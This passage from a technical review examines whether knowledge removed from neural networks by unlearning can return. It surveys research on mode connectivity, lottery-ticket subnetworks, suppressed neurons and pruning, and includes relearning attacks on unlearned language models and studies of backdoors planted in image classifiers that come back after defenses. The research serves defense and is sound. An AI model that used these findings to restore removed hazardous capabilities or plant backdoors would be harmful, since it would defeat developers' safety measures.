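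The remaining barriers shrank as networks became wider and deeper. Draxler and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity, which lets neurons exchange roles, as they did in the two-neuron network once it had a third neuron. They conjecture that all the low-loss settings form a single connected region. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found that the connections form volumes with many dimensions rather than a few thin curves.

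None of this gives an attacker an easy way to recover the removed capability. Both search methods require the weights at both ends of the path, and someone who already has the model with the capability doesn't need a path to it. Finding one path also took Draxler and colleagues about as much computation as training the network.

### When training runs stay linearly connected

Frankle and colleagues investigated when a straight line between two trained networks stays in a low-loss region. They trained a network for some number of updates, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different order of examples and different random distortions of the images. Then they measured the error barrier along the straight line between the finished copies.

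When the copies separated at the start of training, error on the line between them rose to the level of guessing in every network except the smallest. ResNet-20 copies that separated after 2,000 of 63,000 updates, about 3% of training, had no barrier. For VGG-16, 1.5% of training was enough, while ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, needed 20%. Copies that separate later have less time to drift apart, so the researchers also trained every ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copy for the full length after the split, and the results were the same.

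Unlearning and relearning start from a finished model, long after these points, but the original, unlearned and relearned models need not all lie in one linearly connected region. The copies in these experiments were trained for the same objective on the same data, whereas unlearning changes the objective. Siddiqui and colleagues found that some unlearning methods create barriers in vision models.

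### Low loss on which data?

Whether a path has low loss depends on the data used to measure it. An original model, an unlearned model and a retrained one can all do well on the retain set, so a path with low loss on that set can run from models without the capability to models with it. Such a path makes it possible for the capability to return, but training won't necessarily follow it.

Two edits to the two-neuron network show the difference. The first sets $a_2$ to zero, and the second sets both $w_2$ and $a_2$ to zero. The table describes the straight line from each edited network, at $t=0$, back to the original, at $t=1$.

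| Edit | Loss on the retained example | Loss on the forget example | Updates to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_2 = 0$ | 0 everywhere | $4.5\,(1-t)^2$ | 7 |
| $w_2 = a_2 = 0$ | 0 everywhere | $4.5\,(1-t^2)^2$ | Never |

On both lines, the retained loss stays at zero and the forget loss falls from 4.5 to zero. Plain gradient descent still can't leave the second starting point, because the slope there is zero. Training on the retained example alone restores neither network, because it never changes the second neuron's weights.

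What matters during training is the slope. A small update with step size $\eta$ on data with loss $L_{\text{train}}$ changes the forget loss by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_f(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta).$$

Training on retained data starts to restore the capability if the gradient of the retained loss, $\nabla L_r$, points in a similar direction to the gradient of the loss on the removed capability. The capability keeps returning only if the two gradients stay aligned as the weights change. Whether a low-loss path exists is not part of this condition. In the middle of a region where the retained loss is flat, $\nabla L_r$ is close to zero, so training on retained data tends to move the weights very little.

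*Distance Is Not Enough* applies similar reasoning to language models. In a linear layer, each weight's gradient is proportional to its input's activation, so relearning data that never activate an input can't change the weights attached to it. FRP, the paper's removal method, therefore deletes weights whose inputs are much more active on the forget set than on the retain set. The protection weakened when the attacker also had forget-set data. In two language models, a measure of how much forgotten text could be extracted rose by 0.034 after relearning on retained data and by 0.102 after relearning on both retained and forget-set data.

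The model retrained from scratch is the clearest evidence against step 2 as an explanation for fast relearning. In the experiments of Siddiqui and colleagues, fine-tuning on retained images restored accuracy on the forgotten airplanes in unlearned classifiers but not in the retrained model. The retrained and original models were both accurate ResNets trained on almost the same CIFAR-10 images, so the work of Garipov, Draxler and their colleagues suggests that a curved low-loss path connected them too. If so, a low-loss path led from the retrained model back to the capability, but fine-tuning didn't follow it.

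### Forgetting inside a connected region

In *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) trained a network on one task, then continued training two copies of it. The copy trained only on a second task largely forgot the first, while the copy trained on both tasks retained both. The tasks were either recognising handwritten digits rotated by different angles or recognising images from different groups of CIFAR-100 classes.

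The loss on the second task stayed low along the straight line between the two copies. On that task's data, the network that had lost the first task was therefore linearly connected to a network that could do both. Training on the second task could have ended anywhere on that line with low loss, but it ended at a point where the network could no longer do the first task.

Distance gave the wrong answer in these experiments. After five tasks, the forgetful network was closer to the network trained on the first task than the one that had remembered it. Mirzadeh and colleagues explain this with the curvature of the first task's loss. If $\Delta$ is the change in the weights and $H$ is the matrix of curvatures at the first solution, the rise in loss is approximately

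$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top} H\,\Delta .$$

A short move in steep directions can do much more damage than a long move in flat ones. After five epochs of training per task, the change in the forgetful network overlapped with the steepest directions, while the change in the other network was almost at right angles to them. After 20 epochs this difference had disappeared, although one network still forgot and the other didn't, so the approximation doesn't hold over longer moves. These experiments examine what makes a network forget and don't measure how long it takes to relearn.

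The connected low-loss regions that might allow a capability to return also allow a developer to remove it. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* with backdoors, which someone plants by tampering with the training data so that a small pattern in an image makes the model give a chosen label. They used 2,500 clean images to train a curve between the weights of two VGG networks with the same backdoor. The backdoor worked almost every time at both ends of the curve. A tenth of the way along, it worked on 1.1% of images, and accuracy on clean images was 88%, at least as good as at the ends.

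Most of the networks along the curve lacked the backdoor, so a path that performs well on clean data can lead out of a behaviour and back into it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images did nearly as well, with 84% accuracy and a backdoor that worked 1.5% of the time. But on photographs of house numbers, with only 250 clean images, the backdoor worked on 4.3% of images using the curve and 63% after fine-tuning, at equal clean accuracy.

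A low backdoor success rate at release was again of little use in predicting relearning. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) briefly retrained classifiers after several methods had removed a backdoor. For two of the best methods, the backdoor's success rate returned to about 82% and 85% on average. Classifiers that had never had the backdoor stayed resistant, as did those whose backdoor had been removed using the true trigger pattern with correct labels. A developer normally wouldn't know the trigger pattern.

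Min and colleagues found that this last kind of removal had moved the model further along the path away from the backdoored one. They then designed Path-Aware Minimization, which pushes models further along the path by computing each update at a point between the repaired and backdoored models. Models repaired this way resisted relearning much better. This suggests that a model's position on a path matters more than whether the path exists. But moving further along a path usually also increases the distance from the original model, so we can't tell from this experiment whether position or distance was responsible.

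### Models that solve a task in different ways

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, asked whether low-loss paths also connect models that reach the same answers by different means. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images in a position that revealed the label. A ResNet-18 trained on these images learned to use the box, while one trained on unmarked images used the picture and ignored the box. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. Moving the box at random badly hurt the first model's performance but did not affect the second's, so the two models were mechanistically dissimilar.

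A curved low-loss path between the two models was easy to find, and some such path provably exists if the network has enough spare weights. The straight line between the models had a loss barrier, even after their neurons were matched. Any path between these models has to change how the network makes its predictions at some point, even if the loss looks constant.

This led Lubana and colleagues to conjecture that if two good models aren't linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries, they must use different mechanisms. They show that this holds for a network with one hidden layer in a simplified setting and support it with experiments on larger networks. They also note that the converse doesn't follow, since models that use different mechanisms can still be linearly connected. For example, any two solutions of a linear model are linearly connected, whatever features they use. The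 original and edited two-neuron networks are another example, because only one of them responds to negative inputs, yet the retained loss is zero all along the line between them.

One model had learned to rely on the box from training data in which 60% of the images were marked. After fine-tuning on 2,500 unmarked images with a moderate step size, it reached 75.7% accuracy on unmarked images. But when the picture was swapped for another and the box was left in place, the model still gave the label indicated by the box 83.4% of the time. Models fine-tuned with small or moderate step sizes usually stayed linearly connected to the original and kept its mechanism. This is close to the conclusion about unlearning in step 4, that the model's behaviour on the fine-tuning data changes but most of the mechanism behind the old behaviour remains.

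Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning, the method that Siddiqui and colleagues later adapted for unlearning, comes from this work. It reduced reliance on the box to 8.75%, about the level of guessing, with 74.1% accuracy on unmarked images. The original version has one term that raises a barrier and another that matches the model's average internal activations on marked and unmarked images. Lubana and colleagues found that both terms were important. The unlearning version has only the barrier term, so training has to create a barrier, but nothing specifies which mechanism should change. This may be one reason it did worse than methods that increased distance.

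### Paths between unlearned models

In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri extend the idea to models that are supposed to have lost something. They start with two unlearned models, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, made from the same original. A path $\phi$ between them counts as connected if it satisfies two conditions at every $t$:

$$L_r(\phi(t)) \le (1-t)\,L_r(\theta_1) + t\,L_r(\theta_2),$$

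$$L_f(\phi(t)) \ge (1-t)\,L_f(\theta_1) + t\,L_f(\theta_2).$$

The first condition requires the loss to stay low on retained data, as in ordinary mode connectivity. The second requires it to stay high on the forget set, so a barrier there is a drop in loss. Neither condition refers to the original model.

The first version, from April 2025, covered TOFU and three classification tasks: recognising CIFAR-10 images, identifying drug interactions in medical text, and judging statements about pairs of photographs. The July 2026 revision added WMDP's computer-security questions and MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting books and news articles. For language models, Cheng and Amiri tested reversed training alone, GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU. For classifiers, they tested reversed training, two methods that train on wrong labels (one of which changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set),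 and Bad Teaching, which makes the model imitate an incompetent network on the forget set. They tried straight lines and trained curves, and evaluated 16 models along each.

A smooth curve often connected two models produced by the same method with different random seeds. With NPO and SimNPO on MUSE, all the models along the curve had forgotten the material and kept their other knowledge. With reversed training, GradDiff, and RMU, some smooth curves connected models that had unlearned badly.

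The next table gives the largest barrier for three sizes of language model and three sizes of forget set. Cheng and Amiri measured the barrier as the rise above the worse endpoint, averaged over their measures of forgetting.

| Share of data to forget | 1 billion weights | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 8.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

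Barriers shrank as either the model or the forget set grew, but Cheng and Amiri report that the cases with smoother paths also had worse unlearning. A low barrier between unlearned models can be a sign that unlearning failed, because two models that had forgotten nothing could both be nearly identical to the original, and the path between them would then be smooth.

Different training procedures seemed to lead to separate regions. Cheng and Amiri varied whether unlearning used curriculum learning, which presents examples in a planned order, and whether it used second-order optimisation, which uses curvature as well as slope. When both models came from the same procedure, the largest barrier was between 1.2 and 3.0. It was 8.8 when only one model used curriculum learning, and 8.1 when only one used second-order optimisation.

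Calling these regions disconnected overstates the results. A search that finds no low-loss curve of one simple shape doesn't rule out a more complicated path, and the barrier of 18.1 in the table is larger than either of these barriers. The first version concluded that models trained with fundamentally different optimisation techniques could reach the same region, and the revision still describes such curved connections for some classifiers. It matters more for permanence that two removals can be far from each other and equally close to the original model.

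### Differences along a smooth path

Models on one smooth path can differ greatly in ways the path was not trained to control. Along a curve between two RMU models on MUSE's news articles, measures of forgetting and retained knowledge hardly changed, but a privacy score, for which zero is best, ranged from −100 to +100. With Bad Teaching on the drug-interaction task, accuracy on the forget set was steady while accuracy on retained and new examples varied widely. If privacy can change this much inside one region, relearning time might too, and being in the region does not guarantee a particular privacy score or relearning time.

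The comparison with retrained models has a similar limit. Cheng and Amiri found that the straight line from an unlearned model to a retrained one was smooth only for NPO, and they conclude that most unlearning works by different mechanisms from retraining. They cite Lubana and colleagues for the idea that linearly connected models share mechanisms, but the conjecture is the converse, that models which share mechanisms are linearly connected. NPO's smooth line is therefore weak evidence that NPO resembles retraining. The barriers for the other methods fit the conjecture better, although it concerns models that both perform well on the same data, whereas these barriers are in measures of forgetting.

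Cheng and Amiri also examined the straight line from the original model to the unlearned one, which bears more directly on whether the removed behaviour can return. On MUSE, the model behaved like the original along much of this line, then showed strong forgetting within a short stretch. It lost the ability to reproduce passages word for word before it lost knowledge of their content.

A model moving back along the line would therefore recover knowledge before exact wording, and could recover much of that knowledge well before reaching the original weights. That would be consistent with fast relearning. But the line shows only what the intermediate models can do, and relearning may take another route or fail to move along this one.

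### The relearning test

One experiment did measure resistance to relearning. Cheng and Amiri took a trained curve between two NPO models and averaged the weights at three evenly spaced points on it with those of the two endpoints. On WMDP, accuracy on the forget set fell from 24.1% for ordinary NPO to 21.5% for the averaged model, which isn't a meaningful improvement because guessing among four answers gives 25%. But after fine-tuning on general encyclopedia text, the ordinary NPO model quickly regained its computer-security knowledge, while the averaged model resisted relearning much better.

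They credit the smoother landscape around the averaged model, which fits the earlier finding that sharpness-aware unlearning resists small attacks. The curve itself may have contributed little, however. If the three points are at $t = \tfrac14, \tfrac12, \tfrac34$, the formula for the curve gives the average as

$$0.375\,\theta_1 + 0.25\,\theta_M + 0.375\,\theta_2 .$$

Three quarters of the result is a plain average of two unlearned models. Comparing the result with that average would show whether the trained curve helps, and comparing distances from the original model would show whether the averaged model had simply moved further away. The attack also used only general text, so it doesn't test an attacker who has examples of the removed material.

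Of these results, the relearning test and the line back to the original model bear most directly on permanence. The barriers between pairs of unlearned models show how consistently a method reaches similar solutions. This is useful for comparing methods, but it is weak evidence of how far any unlearned model is from relearning the removed behaviour.

### Separating connectivity from distance

The experiments that link barriers to lasting removal have mostly also changed the model's distance from the original. Distance alone is a poor predictor of lasting removal in language models. *Distance Is Not Enough* ranked 30 unlearned models that still worked by how much forgotten content relearning restored. Distance from the original had a correlation of −0.36 with that ranking, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. The correlation weakened to −0.10 when models made with the paper's own removal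 method were left out. FRAG, the score based on which weights had changed, had a correlation of −0.78 with all 30 models and −0.74 without those made by the paper's method.

A cleaner experiment would set distance and connectivity independently. Starting from one original model $\theta_0$, a researcher could add two terms to the usual unlearning objective:

$$L_f^{\text{unlearn}}(\theta) + \lambda L_r(\theta) + \mu\big(\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert - d\big)^2 + \kappa\left(L_r\!\left(\tfrac{\theta + \theta_0}{2}\right) - b\right)^2 .$$

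The third term keeps the model at a chosen distance $d$, and the fourth keeps the retained loss at the midpoint near a chosen level $b$. Two values of each would give four groups of models: near or far, each with or without a barrier. The barrier should be measured on the retained loss because both endpoints should have low retained loss.

The groups would need equal accuracy on the forget and retain sets before relearning, so that a difference in damage couldn't explain a difference in resistance. Matching neurons and standardising the scale of the weights would remove distance and barriers that come only from symmetries. The researcher would also need to check that the changes fell on similar weights in each group, given how well FRAG predicted recovery. The researcher would then run relearning on the same data for every model, tune the optimiser and step size separately for each, and include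 a model retrained from scratch for comparison.

If barriers make removal last, models with a barrier should take longer to relearn than models at the same distance without one. If distance does, the far groups should take longer with or without a barrier. If neither makes a consistent difference, studying the direction of the gradients during relearning would be more useful than studying the shape of the region between the models.

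## Can spare subnetworks rebuild what was removed?

Step 3 of the argument for reversibility relies on spare subnetworks being able to take over from a part of the model that unlearning destroyed. The idea comes from experiments on untrained networks, so it isn't clear what it implies for a model after unlearning.

### Finding a subnetwork that trains alone

Pruning means deleting weights from a network, and engineers have long been able to delete most of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. However, the smaller networks that remained usually learned poorly when engineers trained them again from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, showed that these networks can learn well if each surviving weight goes back to the value it had before training. Their procedure has four steps:

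1. Give the network random weights $\theta_0$.
2. Train the whole network.
3. Delete the weights closest to zero and record the survivors in a mask.
4. Return the survivors to their values in $\theta_0$ and train them alone.

Repeating the last three steps and deleting a few weights each time gives smaller subnetworks than making all the deletions at once. If each round deletes 20% of the remaining weights, a fraction $0.8^n$ is left after $n$ rounds, which is 21% after seven rounds and 3.5% after fifteen.

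Frankle and Carbin first tried this on Lenet, a network with 266,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights, it reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38% sooner than the full network. With 3.6%, about 9,600 weights, it still performed as well as the full network. When they kept the 21% mask but drew new random weights, learning took 2.5 times as long and accuracy fell by half a percentage point. A sparse trainable subnetwork therefore needs starting values that suit its mask. On CIFAR-10, the best subnetworks of some small image classifiers learned up to 3.5 times faster than the full networks.

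This procedure gives an attacker no shortcut. It selects the subnetwork after the whole network has learned the task, so the capability has already returned before the attacker knows which part to train. Finding the smallest subnetworks took 15 or more complete training runs. Ordinary fine-tuning might find a good subnetwork without an explicit search. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that gradient descent works this way, but they didn't test it.

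### Why larger networks need some training first

The procedure failed on deeper networks at the usual step size. Subnetworks of VGG-19 and a 20-layer ResNet did no better with their original starting values than with new random ones. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, fixed this by returning the surviving weights to their values from slightly later in training. Returning to update 100 of 112,000 was enough for VGG-19, and update 500 of 30,000 was enough for the ResNet. On ImageNet, they had to return the weights to their values from 4.4% of the way through training to get a ResNet-50 subnetwork that kept 30% of the weights and lost no accuracy.

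To explain the failures, the researchers trained two copies of each subnetwork on the same data in different orders and measured how far apart the copies ended up. For Lenet, the distance was 20.7 for the selected subnetworks and 58.6 for random ones of the same size. For the ResNet with its original starting values, the distances were 66.4 and 66.7, so the selected subnetworks were no more stable than random ones. The selected subnetworks' stability and accuracy both improved rapidly over the first few hundred updates. The researchers suggest that small subnetworks are especially sensitive to noise early in training.

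In the paper that replaced this one, Frankle and colleagues found that subnetworks matched the full network only when copies trained on the data in different orders were linearly connected. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022) adds that training must be robust to a disturbance as large as pruning causes.

A model that has undergone unlearning is well past the sensitive early stage of training, so it should tolerate damage better than a new network. But in the larger networks, the subnetworks worked only after the whole network had learned something from the task's data. A part of a model that played no role in the original capability may lack this earlier learning.

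### Subnetworks that need no training

A large enough network can even contain a good subnetwork before anyone trains it. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, fixed every weight at a random value and trained a score for each one instead. The network used only the weights with the highest scores in each layer. For the weight $w_{uv}$ from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$, the score changes by

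$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\,Z_u\,w_{uv},$$

where $Z_u$ is the output of neuron $u$, $I_v$ is the total input to neuron $v$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The score rises when the signal through that connection would reduce the loss.

They applied this to Wide ResNet-50, an image classifier with 69 million weights. Keeping 30% of the random weights gave 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as a trained ResNet-34, which is about the size of the subnetwork. The trained Wide ResNet-50 reached 78.1%. Accuracy was only 68% when the random weights followed a normal distribution instead of having one fixed size and random signs.

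Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, found similar subnetworks of random weights for translation. On two benchmarks, the subnetworks reached 98% and 92% of trained models' scores, but only with a pretrained embedding layer, which turns words into lists of numbers. Without the pretrained layer, the scores fell from 34.1 to 29.5 and from 25.2 to 17.3.

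Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved that such subnetworks exist in general. The target can be any ReLU network with $l$ layers and suitably bounded weights. With high probability, a sufficiently wide random network with $2l$ layers contains a subnetwork whose output is within $\epsilon$ of the target's on every input of norm at most 1. The subnetwork needs a constant factor more weights than the target.

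The random network needs twice as many layers because the proof builds each target weight $w$ from two layers, using $wx = \mathrm{relu}(wx) - \mathrm{relu}(-wx)$. It also needs many candidate weights, so that some happen to be close enough to each target weight. This makes its width polynomial in the size of the target and in $1/\epsilon$. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) gives the width as roughly $d^5 l^2/\epsilon^2$ for a target $d$ neurons wide and $l$ layers deep.

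Pensia and colleagues reduced this by adding several random weights together instead of looking for one close match. Suppose the target weight is 0.3 and the random numbers available are 0.61, −0.34, 0.17, −0.82 and 0.48. The closest single number is 0.17, which is off by 0.13, but $0.48 + 0.17 - 0.34 = 0.31$ is off by only 0.01. Since $n$ numbers have $2^n$ subsets, the number of candidates needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$. If $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, the required width falls to about

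$$d\,\log\frac{d\,l}{\min(\epsilon, \delta)} .$$

Ignoring constants, for a target with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the earlier formula gives a width of $10^{21}$ and the new one about 14,000. Pensia and colleagues also proved that the new formula's width is close to the smallest that works for two-layer networks. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, independently reached a logarithmic bound on the number of neurons needed per target weight.

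### Why existence doesn't explain fast relearning

Pensia and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a single random, untrained network contains approximations of all target networks of a given size, including any that have a hazardous capability.

The existence of a suitable subnetwork therefore can't explain why an unlearned model relearns faster than a model that never had the capability. In the news-classification experiment by Rosati and colleagues, the randomly initialised model was by far the slowest to learn. An explanation has to involve a difference between the models, such as how much work it takes to find and train a suitable subnetwork.

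Finding the right subnetwork can take a lot of work, because choosing one is itself a form of learning. Specifying which 30% of 69 million weights to keep can take up to about 61 million bits. The random weights contain no information about the images, so the mask has to contain everything the classifier learned from them. Ramanujan and colleagues searched for 100 epochs, as long as their ordinary training runs. Malach and colleagues note that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can find the best subnetwork for every possible dataset. This worst-case result doesn't rule out fast searches on real data, but it shows that a good subnetwork can exist and still be hard to find.

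The two-neuron network shows what a spare neuron can contribute. Suppose a developer sets both weights of the second neuron to zero, so that gradient descent can never revive it, but the network also has a third neuron. Fine-tuning on the forget example, with the same step size as before, then gives three different results:

| Third neuron's weights | Response to negative inputs | Updates to relearn |
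|---|---|---|
| $w_3 = -1$, $a_3 = 0$ | Strong | 7 |
| $w_3 = -0.1$, $a_3 = 0.1$ | Weak | 13 |
| $w_3 = 1$, $a_3 = 0$ | None | Never |

The network has one spare neuron in every case, but relearning time depends on whether that neuron already responds to the right inputs. If it responds strongly, it restores the behaviour as quickly as the original neuron did after the edit that only set $a_2$ to zero.

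Malach and colleagues prove a related result for larger networks with one hidden layer. If a developer can only keep or delete whole random neurons, the best resulting network is about as good as one where training changes only the outgoing weights. Spare neurons then help only if their existing responses suit the task. A trained model may still have many such neurons after unlearning, because it learned them for the removed capability or related ones.

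### Backups in a trained model

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that a language model can partly compensate for damage without retraining. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport a person played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's original answer.

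In the examples studied, disabling an attention layer caused a later one to contribute more to the answer. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the model, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model's developers trained it without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the compensation must have another cause.

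The model could still produce the answer using weights it already had, so a developer who deletes the layer that seems most responsible for a fact may remove much less than expected. The 70% figure isn't the share of knowledge that the model held in duplicate, because part of the compensation came from weaker suppression of the leading answer. When the researchers disabled layer 23 of 32, weaker suppression accounted for almost all of the compensation. The remaining weights may also give relearning a head start, but the experiment didn't measure this, since the researchers disabled only one layer at a time and trained nothing afterwards.

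### Concepts that return in other neurons

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned three small language models to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the labelling task. For comparison, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen neurons from one model, DistilGPT2. The table gives F1 scores for the whole labelling task, where 1 is perfect.

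| Model and deleted neurons | Before | After deletion | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT seems to have relearned the concept largely in different neurons. The neurons that responded most to place names had been concentrated in the last layer, but after retraining more of them were in the middle layers. The neurons that acquired the concept had often responded to related words before. One had responded strongly to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and after retraining it also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus". This resembles the spare neuron that already had a useful response, although Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new concepts varied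 widely.

The recovery was less rapid than "two epochs" suggests. The training set has 14,987 sentences and the researchers used batches of eight, so two epochs is about 3,700 updates. The models had needed only three epochs to learn the task originally, and the retraining data included labelled place names, so much of the recovery could be ordinary learning. A comparison with a pretrained model that had the same neurons removed, but no previous training on the task, would show how much the earlier training helped.

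The DistilGPT2 results also raise doubts about the ranking of neurons. Deleting the neurons ranked as important lowered the model's score by only 0.049, while deleting random ones lowered it by 0.224. The ranking measures how strongly a neuron responds to place names, which evidently differs from how much the task depends on that neuron.

An informal experiment on OLMo-1B, a small public language model, gives a simpler example of a new route. Setting one unusually influential weight to zero raised the model's perplexity from 17.4 to 2,884. Training a single row of one weight matrix for 400 updates brought it down to 25.2. The repair involved changes across the row rather than simply restoring the missing weight, and keeping only the 16 largest changes made the model much worse. So a very small part of a network can restore a lost function when nearly everything else is intact. But the row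 was trained to match the undamaged model's outputs, and someone trying to reverse a removal normally wouldn't have those.

### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Unlearning by further training usually leaves the old neurons in place. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, examined whether it weakens the neurons that support an answer or strengthens others that work against it. They measured each neuron's influence by multiplying its activation $h_i$ by the effect of a small change in that activation on the probability $P$ of the answer:

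$$A_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial h_i} .$$

A neuron with positive influence supports the answer, and one with negative influence suppresses it. If unlearning erases a fact, the positive influences should shrink. Several common unlearning methods, applied to facts about celebrities in Llama-3.2-3B, instead increased the negative influences more than they reduced the positive ones. The researchers call the neurons responsible for this added suppression "spurious unlearning neurons".

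A third neuron can hide a behaviour in the same way in the two-neuron network. If the second neuron keeps $w_2 = -1$ and $a_2 = 3$, a third with $w_3 = -1$ and $a_3 = -3$ cancels it, and the network's outputs are exactly the same as after setting $a_2 = 0$. With a step size of 0.01, fine-tuning then raises $f(-1)$ above 2.5 in eight updates, compared with about 65 after setting $a_2 = 0$. The second neuron still has its original weights, and small changes to the large weights are enough to stop the two neurons from cancelling.

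Yang and colleagues then retrained their models on part of the forget set and tested them on the rest. Separately, they retrained the models on 1,000 unrelated instructions. The next table shows accuracy on the removed facts for Llama-3.2-3B. SSIUU, their own method, penalizes changes to the negative influences during unlearning.

| Removal method | Retrained on 10% of forget set | Retrained on 30% of forget set | Retrained on unrelated instructions |
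|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed training | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| GradDiff | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 46.7% | 15.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

The researchers used questions with three possible answers and excluded any question that a model still answered correctly after unlearning. Every model therefore started at 0%, but one that had lost the facts and began guessing afresh would get about a third right, so only scores well above 33% are clear evidence that knowledge returned. In the first model, reversed training, GradDiff and RMU exceed 33% after retraining on a tenth of the forget set, but no method does after retraining on unrelated instructions. In a second model, Qwen-2.5-3B, reversed training reached 63.6% after retraining on the unrelated instructions.

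The same issue makes SSIUU's low scores hard to interpret. A model that had forgotten the facts should do about as well as guessing, but a score of 14.8% suggests that the SSIUU model mostly kept giving its earlier wrong answers. Retraining also hardly changed the neurons' influences, with a correlation of 0.99 between their values before and after. SSIUU may have made the model harder to change without erasing more of the facts.

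Other evidence does support erasure. When Yang and colleagues read candidate answers from the model's middle layers, the model unlearned with SSIUU favored the right one of two about half the time, which is the rate expected from guessing. The GradDiff model did so only about a fifth of the time in some layers, which suggests that those layers still distinguished the two answers but favored the wrong one. On TOFU, which scores the overlap with the original answers, SSIUU scored 31.8% and GradDiff 45.4% after retraining on a tenth of the forget set. After retraining on unrelated instructions, both scored 21%.

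As with Deeb and Roger's findings, a simple explanation is that relearning weakens the suppression, so the neurons that originally produced the behaviour do so again. But the influence scores describe only small changes around the current weights, so they don't prove which neurons produce the answer after relearning. A researcher could check by taking the relearned model and disabling the neurons that supported the answer before unlearning. If the model lost the answer but kept unrelated abilities, it was probably relying on those original neurons.

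### Does a sparser model forget better?

If spare capacity helps a capability return, pruning a model before unlearning might make the removal last longer. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, found that pruning does help with a different goal, matching a model retrained from scratch. For reversed training on a single example, they prove that the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights is at most proportional to

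$$\eta^2\, t\, \lVert m \odot (\theta_t - \theta_0) \rVert\, \sigma(m) .$$

Here $m$ is the mask, $\odot$ multiplies it with the weights one by one, $t$ is the number of training updates, and $\eta$ is the step size. The vector $\theta_t - \theta_0$ is the change in the weights during the original training, and $\sigma(m)$ is the largest curvature among the surviving weights. Deleting more weights from a given network can only shrink the last two factors, so the bound becomes tighter.

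Jia and colleagues tested ways to make a ResNet-18 forget one class of CIFAR-10 images. Fine-tuning on the remaining classes was the least effective method on the full network, but it became much more effective once they had pruned more than 90% of the weights. At 99%, accuracy on other images began to fall as forgetting improved. They also made fine-tuning push weights towards zero during unlearning, which improved its measured effectiveness by 77%.

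Jia and colleagues judged the results by accuracy on forgotten, retained and new images, a privacy check, and running time. These measures show how closely the model resembles a retrained one, but not how quickly it relearns. In experiments by Siddiqui and colleagues, the SCRUB model passed a similar privacy check and still recovered almost everything.

The mask can also carry traces of the forgotten data. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) considers requests to delete data made after a model has been pruned. If those data influenced which weights were kept, changing the values of those weights doesn't remove that influence. Frankle and Carbin likewise suspected that the structure of their subnetworks was adapted to the training task. Jia and colleagues recommend a pruning method that depends as little as possible on the forget set.

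Pruning also doesn't constrain an attacker who has the weights, because the pruned weights are zeros that further training can change. In the two-neuron network, setting $a_2$ to zero is a form of pruning, and gradient descent undid it in seven updates. Deleting whole neurons and shrinking the weight matrices would prevent this, but an attacker could add new neurons.

A direct test of step 3 would start by unlearning a capability from full and pruned versions of the same model until the two versions performed equally well on the forget and retain sets. The researcher would then retrain the capability into each version, first with the pruned weights fixed at zero and then with all weights trainable. If spare subnetworks speed up relearning, the pruned model should relearn more slowly than the full model in the first test and catch up in the second. The test would also need full and pruned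 models that never had the capability, since a smaller network might learn everything more slowly.

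## Can symmetries be used to protect a removal?

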